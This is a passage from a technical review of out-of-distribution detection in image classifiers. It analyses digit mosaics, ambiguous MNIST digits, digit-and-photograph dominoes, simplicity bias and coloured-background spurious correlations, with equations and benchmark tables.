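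If disagreement is equal for all four digits, they contribute to the total in the ratio 1,000,000 : 10,000 : 100 : 1, so the first digit supplies 99% of it.

Suppose a letter multiplies the variance for its own position by ten. This makes the excess risk 9.9 times as large if the letter is in the first position, but adds only 9% in the second, 0.09% in the third, and less than a thousandth of one percent in the fourth. Excess risk varies far more than that among ordinary mosaics. If half the networks read an ordinary mosaic's sloppy first digit as a 4 and half as a 9, its excess risk is 12,500,000, as above. If another mosaic has a letter in the last position, and the ten networks read it as ten different digits but agree on the rest, its excess risk is 16.5, so the ordinary mosaic looks about 750,000 times more OOD.

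The calculation explains the sharp drop in detection but not why it levels off above chance. It predicts chance performance in the third and fourth positions, but the measured 0.586 and 0.573 are above 0.5 by several times the reported spread, so at least one of the assumptions must be wrong. The networks probably don't process the digits separately. Their last layers combine features from the whole image, so an odd shape in the fourth quadrant can alter the contribution of the first. A letter such as W also has more ink than most digits, which could shift the prediction in a similar way.

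Training may also contribute to the sharp drop from the first digit to the last. If the digits are uniform and independent, a network that reads only the first digit and predicts the mean for the other three already explains 99% of the variance in $y$. Learning the last digit would add almost nothing, and a network that ignores the last quadrant can't react to a letter there.

One way to test these explanations would be to change the target from the number to the sum of the digits, so that every position has a weight of one. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) uses a similar task, in which a network predicts the sum of three MNIST digits stacked like the colour channels of a photograph. High digits are rare in training, but every test input contains at least one 9. The study measures how well networks generalize, not whether they detect the shift,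 but it compares a network that processes each digit separately with one that mixes the digits from the first layer. If ensembles of both kinds were given inputs with one digit replaced by a letter, any gap between them would show how much the mixing matters.

A letter is equally unfamiliar in all four quadrants, so the AUROCs cannot be measuring novelty. The excess risk measures how much the predicted number varies between networks. A novel input raises it only if it affects the prediction, and even then the networks may agree. If all ten read a capital B as an 8, the score stays low in any position.

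### Whether detectors answer the wrong question

Li and colleagues make this complaint about OOD detection in general. A detector should estimate whether an image comes from a different distribution. Scores based on logits, such as the maximum softmax probability, instead measure how unsure the classifier is about which known label to assign. Scores based on features, such as the Mahalanobis score, measure how far the image's features are from those of the training images. They argue that no adjustment to the scores can fix this, because training only on known classes doesn't require a classifier to learn what separates them from everything else.

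Their evidence is that logit-based scores make errors in both directions. ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, contains many images that show objects from several classes. These images are ID by definition, but the classifier rightly assigns them low confidence. The scores separate them from photographs of classes outside the 1,000 with an AUROC of only about 0.6. OOD images also often get confident predictions. Across 14 models trained on ImageNet, the average FPR95 of the logit-based scores was over 60%.

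The 0.6 figure comes from a subset of ID images chosen because they are hard to label, so it shows which ID images are likely to cause false alarms, not how well the detectors work overall. The FPR95 result doesn't depend on how that subset was chosen.

Li and colleagues tested feature-based scores by training a network on images of airplanes, cats and trucks and then giving it images of dogs. The features of the dogs overlapped almost entirely with those of the cats, and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537. The training task did not require the network to learn how cats differ from dogs.

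A second problem remains even when the features contain the difference. On ImageNet, Li and colleagues raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score by more than ten percentage points on average by keeping only the most useful directions in feature space. But they needed the OOD images to find those directions, and the directions that helped with one OOD set hurt with others. A designer who doesn't know what kind of novelty to expect can't choose the directions in advance.

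Ensembles are supposed to improve OOD detection because they measure epistemic uncertainty. Li and colleagues argue that this uncertainty shrinks with more ID data, while OOD images remain just as possible. They show this with a classifier for airplanes, dogs and trucks that has fixed features and uncertain weights in its final layer. As the training set grew, its detection performance worsened and approached that of a classifier without uncertain weights.

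This argument is strongest for models whose parameters the data can determine, such as that final layer. Whole networks that start from different random weights may classify every digit the same way and still give different outputs for a B, because no number of digits determines the right output for a letter. Mosaics would be a good way to test whether the argument applies to whole networks, since 60,000 training digits can form an almost unlimited number of them. If it does, the AUROC of 0.903 for a letter in the first position should fall as the networks train on more mosaics.

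Li and colleagues also warn that detection and generalization can conflict. Outlier exposure, which trains a classifier to be uncertain about a chosen set of OOD images, improved detection of most semantic shifts they tried but lowered accuracy on covariate-shifted images of known classes by more than ten percentage points.

Other composed-digit tests from 2025 and 2026 concentrate on generalization, and the two described here do not measure detection. *Learning Compositional Latent Structure with Vector Networks* (2026) trains networks to reconstruct single digits and tests them on sums, differences and overlays of several digits. Reconstruction error rises steeply on these mixtures for an ordinary autoencoder and less for the proposed vector network. The smaller rise shows better generalization, but detectors often use reconstruction error as their score, and that score cannot separate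 mixtures from single digits if a network reconstructs both equally well. *Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery* (2026) withholds certain pairings of digit colour and background colour and tests whether a model can generate them.

### Ambiguous digits that are not new

Dirty-MNIST separates uncertainty about the label from novelty. In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) combined MNIST with Ambiguous-MNIST, a set of generated digits, each with several plausible labels. Both are in the training data, so an image halfway between a 4 and a 9 is ID however uncertain its label is. Fashion-MNIST is the OOD data.

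For an ensemble of classifiers, the two kinds of uncertainty add up to the entropy of the average prediction:

$$\underbrace{H\big(\bar{p}(y\mid x)\big)}_{\text{predictive}} = \underbrace{I(y;\theta\mid x)}_{\text{epistemic}} + \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{M}\textstyle\sum_i H\big(p_i(y\mid x)\big)}_{\text{aleatoric}}$$

Here $p_i$ is the prediction of network $i$, $\bar{p}$ is the average over the $M$ networks, $H$ is entropy, and $I$ is the mutual information between the label and the network's parameters $\theta$. Suppose every network assigns probability one half to 4 and one half to 9. The average prediction is the same, with an entropy of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, and all of the uncertainty is aleatoric because the networks agree. If instead half the networks are certain of a 4 and half are certain of a 9, the average prediction and its entropy don't change, but all of the uncertainty is epistemic.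 A detector that uses only the average prediction can't distinguish these cases.

Mukhoti and colleagues found that softmax entropy, computed from a single network, separated clear digits from ambiguous ones but not digits from clothing. The entropy for clothing could be anywhere from low to high. *Logit Disagreement* (2025) repeats the comparison and also finds that entropy poorly separates Dirty-MNIST from Fashion-MNIST. A standard test on clean MNIST would miss this weakness, because clean MNIST has few ambiguous digits to confuse with OOD images.

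Their remedy is to use two scores. Entropy measures ambiguity, and a density fitted to the network's features after training, with one Gaussian per class, measures novelty. The density works only if the network keeps different images apart, which they express as a condition on distances:

$$K_L\, d(x_1, x_2) \;\le\; d\big(h(x_1), h(x_2)\big) \;\le\; K_U\, d(x_1, x_2)$$

The lower bound stops the network from giving two very different images nearly the same features $h$. The upper bound stops small changes in the image from causing large changes in the features. To encourage both, Mukhoti and colleagues limited how strongly each layer can stretch its input and used an architecture with shortcut connections between layers. The densities of digits and clothing did not overlap in this network, but they did in two older architectures without these constraints. The density did not separate clear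 digits from ambiguous ones in any of these networks, so neither score can replace the other.

This partly answers the cats-and-dogs example, because the lower bound should prevent overlapping features. But the gain on photographs was modest. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, the density reached an AUROC of 0.979 on SVHN, compared with 0.944 for softmax entropy. On CIFAR-100, whose classes are much closer to those of CIFAR-10, it reached 0.913, compared with 0.894.

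Dirty-MNIST remains in wide use. *Uncertainty-Preserving QBNNs* (2025) describes it as the main community standard for testing both kinds of uncertainty. The test uses one AUROC for separating clear digits from ambiguous ones and another for separating all digits from clothing. Only the first comparison comes close to changing a single factor. Clothing differs from digits in almost every respect, so letters would make a harder and more informative OOD set.

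### When a user may ignore novelty

Not every user wants to know about novelty for its own sake. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) proposes that a monitor should reject the inputs on which the model is wrong. It defines the scope of a model $f$ as

$$D_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\}$$

where $\Omega(x)$ is the correct answer, and calls the detection of everything else out-of-model-scope detection. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) similarly recommends keeping an image if the prediction matches what a person would expect, whichever dataset the image comes from. Under both proposals, a monitor should accept a house number that the network reads correctly and reject an MNIST digit that it misreads.

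This reply supports the mosaic score only if the user tolerates small errors and accepts any prediction with $|f(x) - \Omega(x)| \le \tau$. A letter in the last quadrant hardly changes the number, so with $\tau = 10$ the monitor can miss it without harm. Without that tolerance, the definition requires an exact answer. If the last quadrant contains a B, no four-digit number is correct, so the monitor should reject the image, just as it should when the B comes first.

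Even this user would be dissatisfied with the results. A misread second digit can change the number by hundreds, but the AUROC for detecting a letter there is only 0.589, barely higher than for the last position. Disagreement about the first digit in ordinary images makes it hard to detect errors that the user still cares about.

How much error to tolerate depends on what the number is for. *Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges* (Wagstaff, 2026) compares postcodes with amounts on cheques. Any wrong digit in a postcode can send a letter to the wrong place, so only a fully correct code counts as a success. On a cheque, an error in the thousands of dollars costs much more than one in the cents. The choice of error measure also affects which model looks best. Wagstaff tested seven classifiers on cheques. The lowest share of misread amounts was 3.3%, but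 a classifier that misread 4.6% had a smaller total error in dollars.

Li and colleagues accept part of the reply, saying that many users would rather have a model that keeps working when handwriting is replaced by type than one that flags the change. The remaining disagreement is about new classes, and it depends on what happens after an alarm. If the system only discards one prediction, it can ignore novelty that doesn't affect that prediction. If someone also checks the scanner or collects new training data in response, a letter in the last quadrant is as informative as one in the first.

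*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) also uses the term out-of-model-scope, but bases it on the network's internal features instead of its errors. It applies the term to inputs that fail to activate the features on which the output normally relies. An image can look normal and produce a confident prediction without activating those features. A monitor that checks for them might catch the case in which all ten networks classify a B as an 8, provided that the B does not activate the same features as a real 8.

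### Four digits from one writer

MNIST doesn't record who wrote each digit, so a random mosaic usually combines the handwriting of four people, whereas one person normally writes all the digits of a real number. Wagstaff kept to one writer per number in three datasets of postcodes, cheque amounts and times of day. The images come from QMNIST, a reconstruction of MNIST that identifies the writer of each of its 402,953 digits. For each item, Wagstaff chose a number, then one of the writers set aside for testing, and then images of the required digits by that writer. Each dataset has 10,000 items.

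When one person wrote all the digits in a number, the clear ones can help a reader identify an unclear one. In one of Wagstaff's examples, the last digit of 62985 could pass for a 9, but the same person's 9 in the middle looks different, which makes a 5 more likely. The other digits in a random mosaic don't provide this clue.

Shared handwriting also changes how often a detector raises false alarms. Suppose that a detector averages a novelty score over four digits, and that each score has a standard deviation of 1. If the four scores are independent, their average has a standard deviation of 0.5. If they have a correlation of 0.3 because one person wrote them all (an invented figure), it is

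$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + 3 \times 0.3}{4}} \approx 0.69$$

If the scores follow a bell curve, a threshold that rejects 5% of random mosaics would reject about 12% of real handwritten numbers. The extra false alarms would come mostly from people with unusual handwriting, because all their digits look odd.

Recognition errors may cluster in the same way. Wagstaff's best network misread 0.83% of single digits. If errors were independent and equally likely for every digit, it would misread 4.1% of five-digit postcodes, but it misread only 3.0%. Wagstaff points to differences in how common and difficult each digit is. A shared writer could also contribute, because errors concentrated in a few people's postcodes affect fewer postcodes.

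These datasets are still less realistic than scans of handwritten numbers. Wagstaff joined separate images of digits written on forms, so the numbers don't show how people space or connect digits when they write them together. All the writers were either US Census Bureau employees or high school students in Maryland.

The datasets test recognition, but their writer labels would also support a detection benchmark. Researchers could take a number written by one person, replace one digit with the same digit in someone else's handwriting, and label the result OOD. Someone checking for altered cheques would want to detect this change. A score based on disagreement about the number would probably stay near 0.5 whichever digit was replaced, because the number has not changed.

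## Digits joined to photographs, and features that a detector cannot see

In the four-digit mosaics, a letter in the last quadrant barely changes the predicted number, so a score based on it barely changes either. A network can also stop using half of an image. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) introduces a dataset that makes this easy to measure. Each image, which later researchers call a domino, has an MNIST digit above a CIFAR-10 photograph. One class always pairs a 0 with an automobile, and the other always pairs a 1 with a truck.

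Either the digit or the photograph is enough to predict the label. GoogLeNet, a standard image classifier, reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone. But the digits are simpler, since a linear classifier can tell 0s from 1s, while telling automobiles from trucks takes a more complicated boundary. Shah and colleagues measure a feature's simplicity by the minimum number of linear pieces a boundary needs to achieve the best possible accuracy using that feature. They can count the pieces only in their synthetic data, so the measure applies to photographs only by analogy. Simplicity bias is the tendency of ordinary training to produce networks that rely on the simplest feature available.

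### Shuffling one half at a time

Shah and colleagues tested which half of the image a trained network uses by shuffling one half across the test images and leaving the other half and the label in place. Shuffling the digits leaves a truck labeled "truck" but puts a 0 or a 1 above it at random. A network that uses only the digits should then do no better than guessing, while shuffling the photographs instead should not affect its accuracy. Shuffling is a cleaner test than blanking out one half because every shuffled half is still an ordinary digit or photograph, whereas a blank is unfamiliar to the network.

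They report the area under the precision-recall curve rather than AUROC. This area is close to the average precision defined earlier, and guessing scores about 0.5 here. Shuffling the photographs left the score at 1.00, the maximum, for all four architectures they tried. The table shows the results of shuffling the digits for three choices of classes.

| Architecture | 0 + automobile or 1 + truck | 1 + automobile or 4 + truck | 0 + airplane or 1 + ship |
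|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| ResNet50 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.54 |

None of the networks made substantial use of the photographs. A few values are slightly above 0.50, so some networks may have used the photographs a little, but a small class imbalance would have the same effect.

The bias also persisted when the evidence strongly favoured the complicated features. Fully connected networks trained on synthetic data with one simple feature and 249 complicated ones used only the simple one, even though every feature was perfectly predictive. In another experiment, the simple feature allowed at most 95% accuracy, while each complicated feature allowed 100%. The networks used the simple feature and got about 95%, although networks trained without it learned the complicated features and reached 100%.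 A plausible explanation is that the network learns the simple feature first and then makes too few errors for training to teach it the others.

### From classification to detection

These were all tests of classification. Shah and colleagues warn that detectors based on a network's outputs may fail for the same reason, but they did not run any detectors. The consequence is easiest to derive for a linear classifier. Let $w$ be the weights for one logit and let $c$ be a change to the input. Then

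$$w\cdot(x+c) = w\cdot x + w\cdot c$$

Adding $c$ to an input $x$ leaves the logit $w\cdot x$ unchanged if $w\cdot c = 0$. With $w = (3, 0)$ and $x = (2, 5)$, the logit is 6, and it is still 6 after adding $c = (0, 100)$, even though the input has moved a distance of 100. If this holds for every logit, then the maximum softmax probability, the energy score and any other function of the logits also stay the same. If every OOD image is an ID image plus such a $c$, the scores of the two sets have the same distribution, and the AUROC is 0.5.

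The logits of the domino networks allow a similar inference about one kind of OOD image, a domino whose halves don't match, such as a 1 above an automobile. This is a compositional novelty. Shah and colleagues plotted the logits for one class before and after shuffling the photographs, and the two distributions essentially overlapped. Call the distribution for matching dominoes $p$ and the distribution for mismatched ones $q$. Shuffling produces roughly half of each, so

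$$p = \tfrac{1}{2}p + \tfrac{1}{2}q$$

which is only possible if $q = p$. A detector that scores a domino by this logit should therefore get an AUROC of about 0.5 on mismatched dominoes. The comparison of logits is essential here. A precision-recall area of 1.00 shows only that the two classes stay in the right order, and confidence could have dropped on every mismatched domino without changing that order.

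The inference doesn't automatically extend to a photograph of a frog. Shuffling only replaces automobiles and trucks with other automobiles and trucks, and a nonlinear network that gives the same output for all of these could still respond differently to an object absent from its training data. Shah and colleagues searched for a single small pattern that would spoil a DenseNet121's predictions when added to any domino, and 99.3% of the pattern's strength fell on the digit. This suggests that the photographs have little influence in general, but a frog is a much larger change than a faint pattern. A simple, direct test would be to keep the digit, replace the truck with a frog, and compute the AUROC.

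An ensemble may not help either. The mosaic detector in the previous section measured disagreement among ten networks, which works only if the networks have learned different things. Shah and colleagues trained ensembles on synthetic data in which the simple feature alone allowed 75% accuracy. Ensembles of three, five and ten networks all stayed at 75%, because every network used that feature and made the same mistakes. If ten networks all base their answers on the digit, they should also agree about a domino whose photograph shows a frog.

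### Two visible dimensions and two invisible ones

Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space*, ask more generally which changes a trained classifier's output can register. For classes with means $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_k$, they define the semantic difference space as

$$\mathcal{S} = \text{span}\{\mu_1-\mu_2, \dots, \mu_{k-1}-\mu_k\}$$

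These are the directions in which the classes differ. They call the directions at right angles to all of these the covariate space. They prove that, under certain assumptions about the data and the training, a linear classifier ends up with zero weight on the covariate space. One reason to expect this is weight decay, which steadily shrinks all weights. If a weight doesn't help separate the classes, nothing keeps it from shrinking to zero.

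Long and colleagues' experiment uses points in four dimensions. The four ID classes have centres at $(2,2,2,2)$, $(2,-2,2,2)$, $(-2,2,2,2)$ and $(-2,-2,2,2)$, and the points spread around each centre with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The classes differ only in the first two coordinates, so the last two make up the covariate space. They rotated the data so that no single input corresponded to a single coordinate, then trained a linear classifier on 1,000 points per class. Finally, they tested whether detectors could tell points of the first class from points around six other centres.

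| OOD centre | Distance from ID centre | AUROC, softmax score | AUROC, energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2, 2, 2) | 0 | 0.516 | 0.498 |
| (2, 2, −2, 2) | 4.0 | 0.514 | 0.502 |
| (2, 2, −2, −2) | 5.7 | 0.505 | 0.505 |
| (0, 2, 2, 2) | 2.0 | 0.784 | 0.752 |
| (0, 2, −2, 2) | 4.5 | 0.786 | 0.732 |
| (0, 2, −2, −2) | 6.0 | 0.795 | 0.737 |

The top row is a control, because its OOD points come from the same distribution as the ID points. Moving the OOD centre 5.7 units away in the covariate space gives the same result as not moving it, although a detector given the direction of the shift would separate the two sets almost perfectly. A shift of only 2 units in the first coordinate is easy to detect, and adding a large covariate shift to it makes almost no difference. GradNorm, a gradient-based detector, showed the same pattern.

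The visible points are also easier to detect because their first two coordinates are centred on $(0, 2)$, halfway between the classes at $(2, 2)$ and $(-2, 2)$, where the classifier's confidence is low. If the centre had moved to $(4, 4)$, the points would be further from every boundary than the ID points are. The classifier's confidence would then be higher for them than for the ID points, and both scores would do worse than chance. A shift within the semantic difference space is therefore necessary for these detectors to work, but it isn't sufficient.

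This theory does not cover dominoes. Long and colleagues extend their argument to nonlinear networks, but they assume that the inputs are independent of one another, and in a domino the digit determines what the photograph shows. The networks used only the digits, even though the two classes differ in both halves of the image. A network's output can therefore be insensitive to a feature that helps to define the classes, as well as to features that don't.

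### Retraining the last layer

A network can compute a feature and then give it almost no weight in the output. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested whether this happens using dominoes, which are images made by stacking one picture on another. The top half was a handwritten 0 or 1, and the lower half was a handwritten 7 or 9, a coat or dress from Fashion-MNIST, or a car or truck from CIFAR-10. The lower half always matched the label, while the top half matched it in 100%, 99% or 95% of the training images.

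When the two halves always matched in training, the networks classified by the top digit, and accuracy was 0% on the worst-performing combination of halves. Kirichenko and colleagues then froze each network and trained a new linear classifier on the features from its final convolutional layer, using a small set of images with equal numbers of each combination. Where the lower half was a digit or a piece of clothing, the new classifier predicted the label accurately even for mismatched dominoes. These networks had therefore learned to represent the lower half, although their original output didn't depend on it.

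The exception was the case that Shah and colleagues had studied, in which the photographs showed cars and trucks and the digit always matched the label in training. The new last layer could not recover the label from those photographs with high accuracy. When the digit was wrong in just 1% of the training images, accuracy rose close to that of a network trained on the photographs alone. The neglect of the photographs therefore depends on an extreme setting, in which the digit always matches the label and the photograph is much harder to learn.

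Kirichenko and colleagues also explain why blanking out the digit would be misleading. A 1 has fewer white pixels than a 0, so the network may treat an empty top half as a 1 and still not use the photograph.

They found the same effect in photographs of land birds and water birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. When the background matched the bird in every training image, accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was only 38.4%. The same network reached 94% when the birds were on a plain grey background. The network had been pretrained on ImageNet, which may partly explain its ability to recognize birds.

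Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, tested how much information about the photographs a network retains in the hard case, using all ten classes. Each digit always appeared with the same class of photograph in training, but digits and photographs were paired at random in testing. A new last layer identified the photograph's class at most about 45% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing and about 90% for a network trained in the same way on plain CIFAR-10. The network therefore retained some information about the photographs, but much of what it could have learned was missing.

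The remaining information was also faint. When Tsoy and Konstantinov discouraged the new last layer from using large weights, its accuracy fell by about 8 percentage points between epochs 64 and 256 of the network's training. Without this restriction there was no such fall, but the weights became about 50 times as large. They conclude that long training may preserve the complicated features, but makes the simple ones so large that a classifier can use the complicated ones only by amplifying them.

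### When distances in feature space can help

The retraining results suggest that a detector based on features can sometimes detect a change that leaves the logits the same. The logits are a linear function of the feature vector, $f(x) = W h(x)$. If a new photograph changes the features by some $c$ with $Wc = 0$, the logits don't change, but the distance from $h(x)$ to the training features may. If the photograph doesn't change $h(x)$, no score computed from those features can detect it. This is an inference from classification results, since neither Kirichenko and colleagues nor Tsoy and Konstantinov tested a detector.

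Long and colleagues deliberately left feature-based detectors out of their four-dimensional experiment. The inputs already contain the true coordinates, so a detector that measures distances in those coordinates would succeed trivially. The expected squared distance from an ID point to the centre of its class is 4, one for each dimension. For a point around $(2, 2, -2, -2)$, the expected squared distance to the same centre is $4 + 32 = 36$. A real network might discard this difference when it computes its features.

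Even if the features preserve the difference, the choice of distance matters. In an invented example, one feature represents the digit and has a standard deviation of 10 within a class, while another represents the photograph and has a standard deviation of 0.2. A frog shifts the photograph feature by 1, or five standard deviations. Ordinary squared distance from the class mean averages about 100 for ID images, and the frog adds only 1. The Mahalanobis score divides each feature's deviation from the mean by its standard deviation, so the average squared distance is 2 and the frog adds 25. Ordinary distance has the same weakness as the mosaic score, in which variation in the first digit hides a change in the last.

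The retrained layers also had an advantage over a detector. Kirichenko and colleagues trained theirs on labelled images in which the two halves often disagreed, as did Tsoy and Konstantinov. A detector normally has only ID images, in which the halves always agree, so its training data provide no information about which faint feature to amplify.

Long and colleagues did compare both kinds of detector on DomainNet, a collection of images of the same objects in several styles, such as paintings, clip art and quick line drawings. They trained some classifiers to recognise objects and others to recognise styles. One of their feature-based detectors, KNN, scores an image by its distance to the nearest training images in feature space.

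| What the classifier learned | OOD images | AUROC, softmax score | AUROC, KNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | Known objects as clip art | 0.530 | 0.737 |
| Styles | New objects in known styles | 0.514 | 0.513 |
| Styles | Known objects as quick drawings | 0.948 | 0.539 |

The clip-art result fits the argument about features. The classifier still named 61.7% of the clip-art objects correctly, compared with 70.8% in the familiar styles, so its output can't have changed very much. Yet KNN often detected the new style. Whether KNN should flag such images is a separate question, because the change is a covariate shift.

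For the classifiers that had learned styles, features gave no advantage on new objects, presumably because training did not require the network to represent which object an image showed. KNN did far worse than the softmax score on quick drawings, and its AUROC varied widely between training runs (standard deviation 0.189). Long and colleagues suggest that the drawings' features sometimes fell close to those of a familiar style. Distances in feature space are therefore a useful second check, but not a general replacement for output scores.

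### Checking which objects appear together

Simplicity bias has since motivated the design of detectors for photographs. Dai, Chen and Yu (2026), in *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis*, argue that a network may classify an image by one easily recognised part and miss the rest. Their example is an ocean scene with a dog, which is a known class, and a shark, which is not. An ordinary classifier's confidence was 52.9%, apparently because of the dog alone. With their method, OCO, it fell to 20.8%.

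OCO divides the image's features into six groups, called slots, which ideally correspond to different objects or parts. The same classifier predicts a class for each slot, and OCO sums the slots' logits to predict the image's class. During training, the slots must also contain enough information to reconstruct the original features. OCO then records the combinations of classes that appear in the training images, such as four slots for "dog" and two for "cat".

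At test time the combination determines how OCO calculates the score:

- If all slots predict the same class, the score is the confidence of the whole prediction multiplied by the highest confidence of any slot.
- If the slots predict several classes in a combination recorded in training, the score combines the confidence of the main class, $p'$, with that of each other class, $p$, as $p' + p - p'p$, and averages over the other classes.
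- If the combination is new, the score is the highest confidence of any slot.

Suppose that two classes have confidences of 0.6 and 0.5. The score is 0.8 if the combination is familiar and 0.6 if it is new. A new combination thus lowers the score but doesn't lead to rejection by itself. (Other detectors check whether the parts of a single object belong together.)

Dai and colleagues used ImageNet as the ID data. Their near-OOD sets were SSB-hard, which contains other ImageNet categories that resemble the known ones, and NINCO, which people had checked by hand for images of known classes. The far-OOD sets were iNaturalist (plants and animals), Textures and OpenImage-O. The full-spectrum version of the test also adds corrupted photographs, artistic renditions and newly collected images of the known classes, all of which the detector should accept. The table gives the average AUROC over the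 five OOD sets for two pre-trained networks.

| Network and test | OCO | Best of nine other detectors |
|---|---|---|
| ViT, standard | 0.860 | 0.839 |
| ViT, full-spectrum | 0.732 | 0.714 |
| DINOv2, standard | 0.878 | 0.870 |
| DINOv2, full-spectrum | 0.774 | 0.740 |

OCO has the best average in every row, but its lead is small and doesn't hold on every OOD set. In the standard test with DINOv2, a detector called OODD reached 0.762 on SSB-hard, against 0.721 for OCO, even though SSB-hard should suit a method that is meant to detect subtle differences in meaning.

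The co-occurrence scoring rules also account for less than half of the improvement. In a smaller experiment with 200 ImageNet classes, the average AUROC was 0.908 with neither the reconstruction requirement nor the scoring rules. Adding only the scoring rules lowered it to 0.894, adding only the reconstruction requirement raised it to 0.928, and adding both raised it to 0.937. The scoring rules help only once the slots have learned to divide the image sensibly.

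The recorded combinations don't always describe real objects. In one photograph of a kelpie, an Australian sheepdog, slots that covered the background predicted "slug" and "stick insect". Such mistakes can still be useful if the network makes them consistently, but the detector is then comparing patterns of predictions, and an unfamiliar scene can produce a familiar pattern. The number of slots is also fixed in advance, and performance dropped sharply with more than six because the slots began to cut single objects into pieces. Dai and colleagues also report that the method is weaker on small objects.

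Their results show that OCO improves detection somewhat, but not that it does so by reducing simplicity bias, because no experiment varied how simple or predictive the parts of an image were. Dominoes would make it possible to vary both. One slot could cover the digit and another the photograph, but the classification loss applies only to the sum of their logits. If the digit's slot alone gets every label right, that loss does little to train the photograph's slot to distinguish an automobile from a truck. The reconstruction requirement might preserve that difference in the slot's features, but OCO's score uses only the slots' predictions.

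## Digits on coloured backgrounds

The domino networks ignored the photograph because the digit was easier to learn. A classifier can likewise ignore the digit if colour is easier to learn. If most 0s in the training data have a red background, the classifier can do well by recognising red, and it may then be confident about anything on a red background, including a 7 it was not trained on.

Researchers first coloured MNIST to study classification. *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space* (Jain, Lawrence and colleagues, 2022) credits the dataset to *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky and colleagues, 2019), a paper on training classifiers to use only features whose link to the label stays the same across data sources. Colour in these images is a spurious correlation, because it is linked to the label in the training data but does not define it. Jain and colleagues used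 coloured digits as one check on a tool that looks for patterns in a classifier's errors, because researchers who plant the link themselves know what a method ought to find.

Ming, Yin and Li (2021) applied the idea to OOD detection in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They call an OOD image "spurious" if it shows new content in a familiar setting, such as a 7 on a red background, and "non-spurious" if both are new.

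### Zeros and ones on four colours

Ming and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, to tell 0s from 1s. The 0s tended to have red or purple backgrounds and the 1s green or pink ones, and a parameter $r$ set the strength of this tendency. Their diagram implies that $r$ is the probability of each of a digit's two usual colours. If so, all four colours are equally likely for either digit at $r = 0.25$, and the background is uninformative. At $r = 0.35$, 70% of the 0s have red or purple backgrounds, and at $r = 0.45$, 90% do.

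The spurious OOD images show other digits on the same four colours. The non-spurious ones are photographs of textures and of scenes (iSUN and LSUN). The table gives FPR95 and then AUROC for the energy score, averaged over four training runs.

| OOD images | r = 0.25 | r = 0.35 | r = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other digits, familiar colours | 5.4% / 0.983 | 13.5% / 0.949 | 30.5% / 0.867 |
| Textures | 0.03% / 0.994 | 0.4% / 0.994 | 9.9% / 0.959 |
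| iSUN | 0.2% / 0.994 | 0.3% / 0.994 | 6.7% / 0.982 |
| LSUN | 0.3% / 0.996 | 0.6% / 0.994 | 6.3% / 0.985 |

The top row is a well-controlled comparison because only the link between colour and label changes between columns. At $r = 0.45$ the detector accepts almost six times as many new digits as when colour is uninformative. The runs at that setting varied a lot (standard deviation 10.4 points), so the exact figure is uncertain, but the rise from 13.5% is about three times its standard error. The classifier's accuracy on ID digits was at least 99.97% at every value of $r$, so the problem would not have been visible there.

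Comparisons between the rows are much less controlled. A photograph of a bedroom differs from a 7 on red in almost every respect, so we can't attribute the gap between the first row and the others to the shared colour alone. The tests don't include a 7 on blue, which would change only the digit and the colour.

### Why a familiar colour raises confidence

Ming and colleagues propose that the classifier adds up evidence from the digit and evidence from the colour. The better colour predicts the label in training, the more weight the classifier gives it. A 7 on red then provides little evidence from its shape, but the red background still counts fully as evidence for "0".

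They make this precise for a linear classifier with two classes, $y = 1$ and $y = -1$. The features that define the label, $z_{\text{inv}}$, are Gaussian with mean $y\mu_{\text{inv}}$. The features of the setting, $z_e$, are Gaussian with mean $y\mu_e$ and variance $\sigma_e^2$, where $e$ is the environment the data come from. The best linear classifier for one environment gives each group of features a weight of $2\mu/\sigma^2$, so it uses any feature whose average differs between the classes, even if that feature doesn't define them.

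Training on several environments might be expected to expose the setting as unreliable. Ming and colleagues prove that it need not. If there are no more environments than there are dimensions in $z_e$, and the means $\mu_e$ are linearly independent, then some direction $p$ of length 1 satisfies

$$\frac{p^\top \mu_e}{\sigma_e^2} = \beta \quad \text{for every environment } e$$

with the same positive $\beta$ throughout. Suppose that there are two environments with means $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$, and that both variances are 1. The direction $p = (0.894, 0.447)$ gives 0.894 in both. Each coordinate of the setting looks unreliable, since it predicts the label in one environment and not in the other, but this combination of the two predicts it equally well in both. A method that searches for stable predictors will accept it.

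Now take an OOD image whose content gives no evidence for either class. If the classes are equally common, the classifier's probability for class 1 is

$$P(y=1 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2\beta\, p^\top z_e}}$$

This depends only on the setting and can take any value between 0 and 1. In the example, a confidence of 99% requires $p^\top z_e = 2.57$. For settings typical of class 1, $p^\top z_e$ has a mean of 0.894 and a standard deviation of 1, so about 5% of them reach 99% confidence. If the means were twice as large, the setting would be a better guide to the label, and about 69% would reach 99% confidence.

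The theorem shows only that such confident mistakes exist. How common they are depends on $\beta$, and the 30.5% in the table does not follow from the theorem. Its assumption about content is also doubtful for digits, since a 7 has much the same stroke as a 1 and would often provide some evidence of its own.

### Landscapes without birds and men without hair

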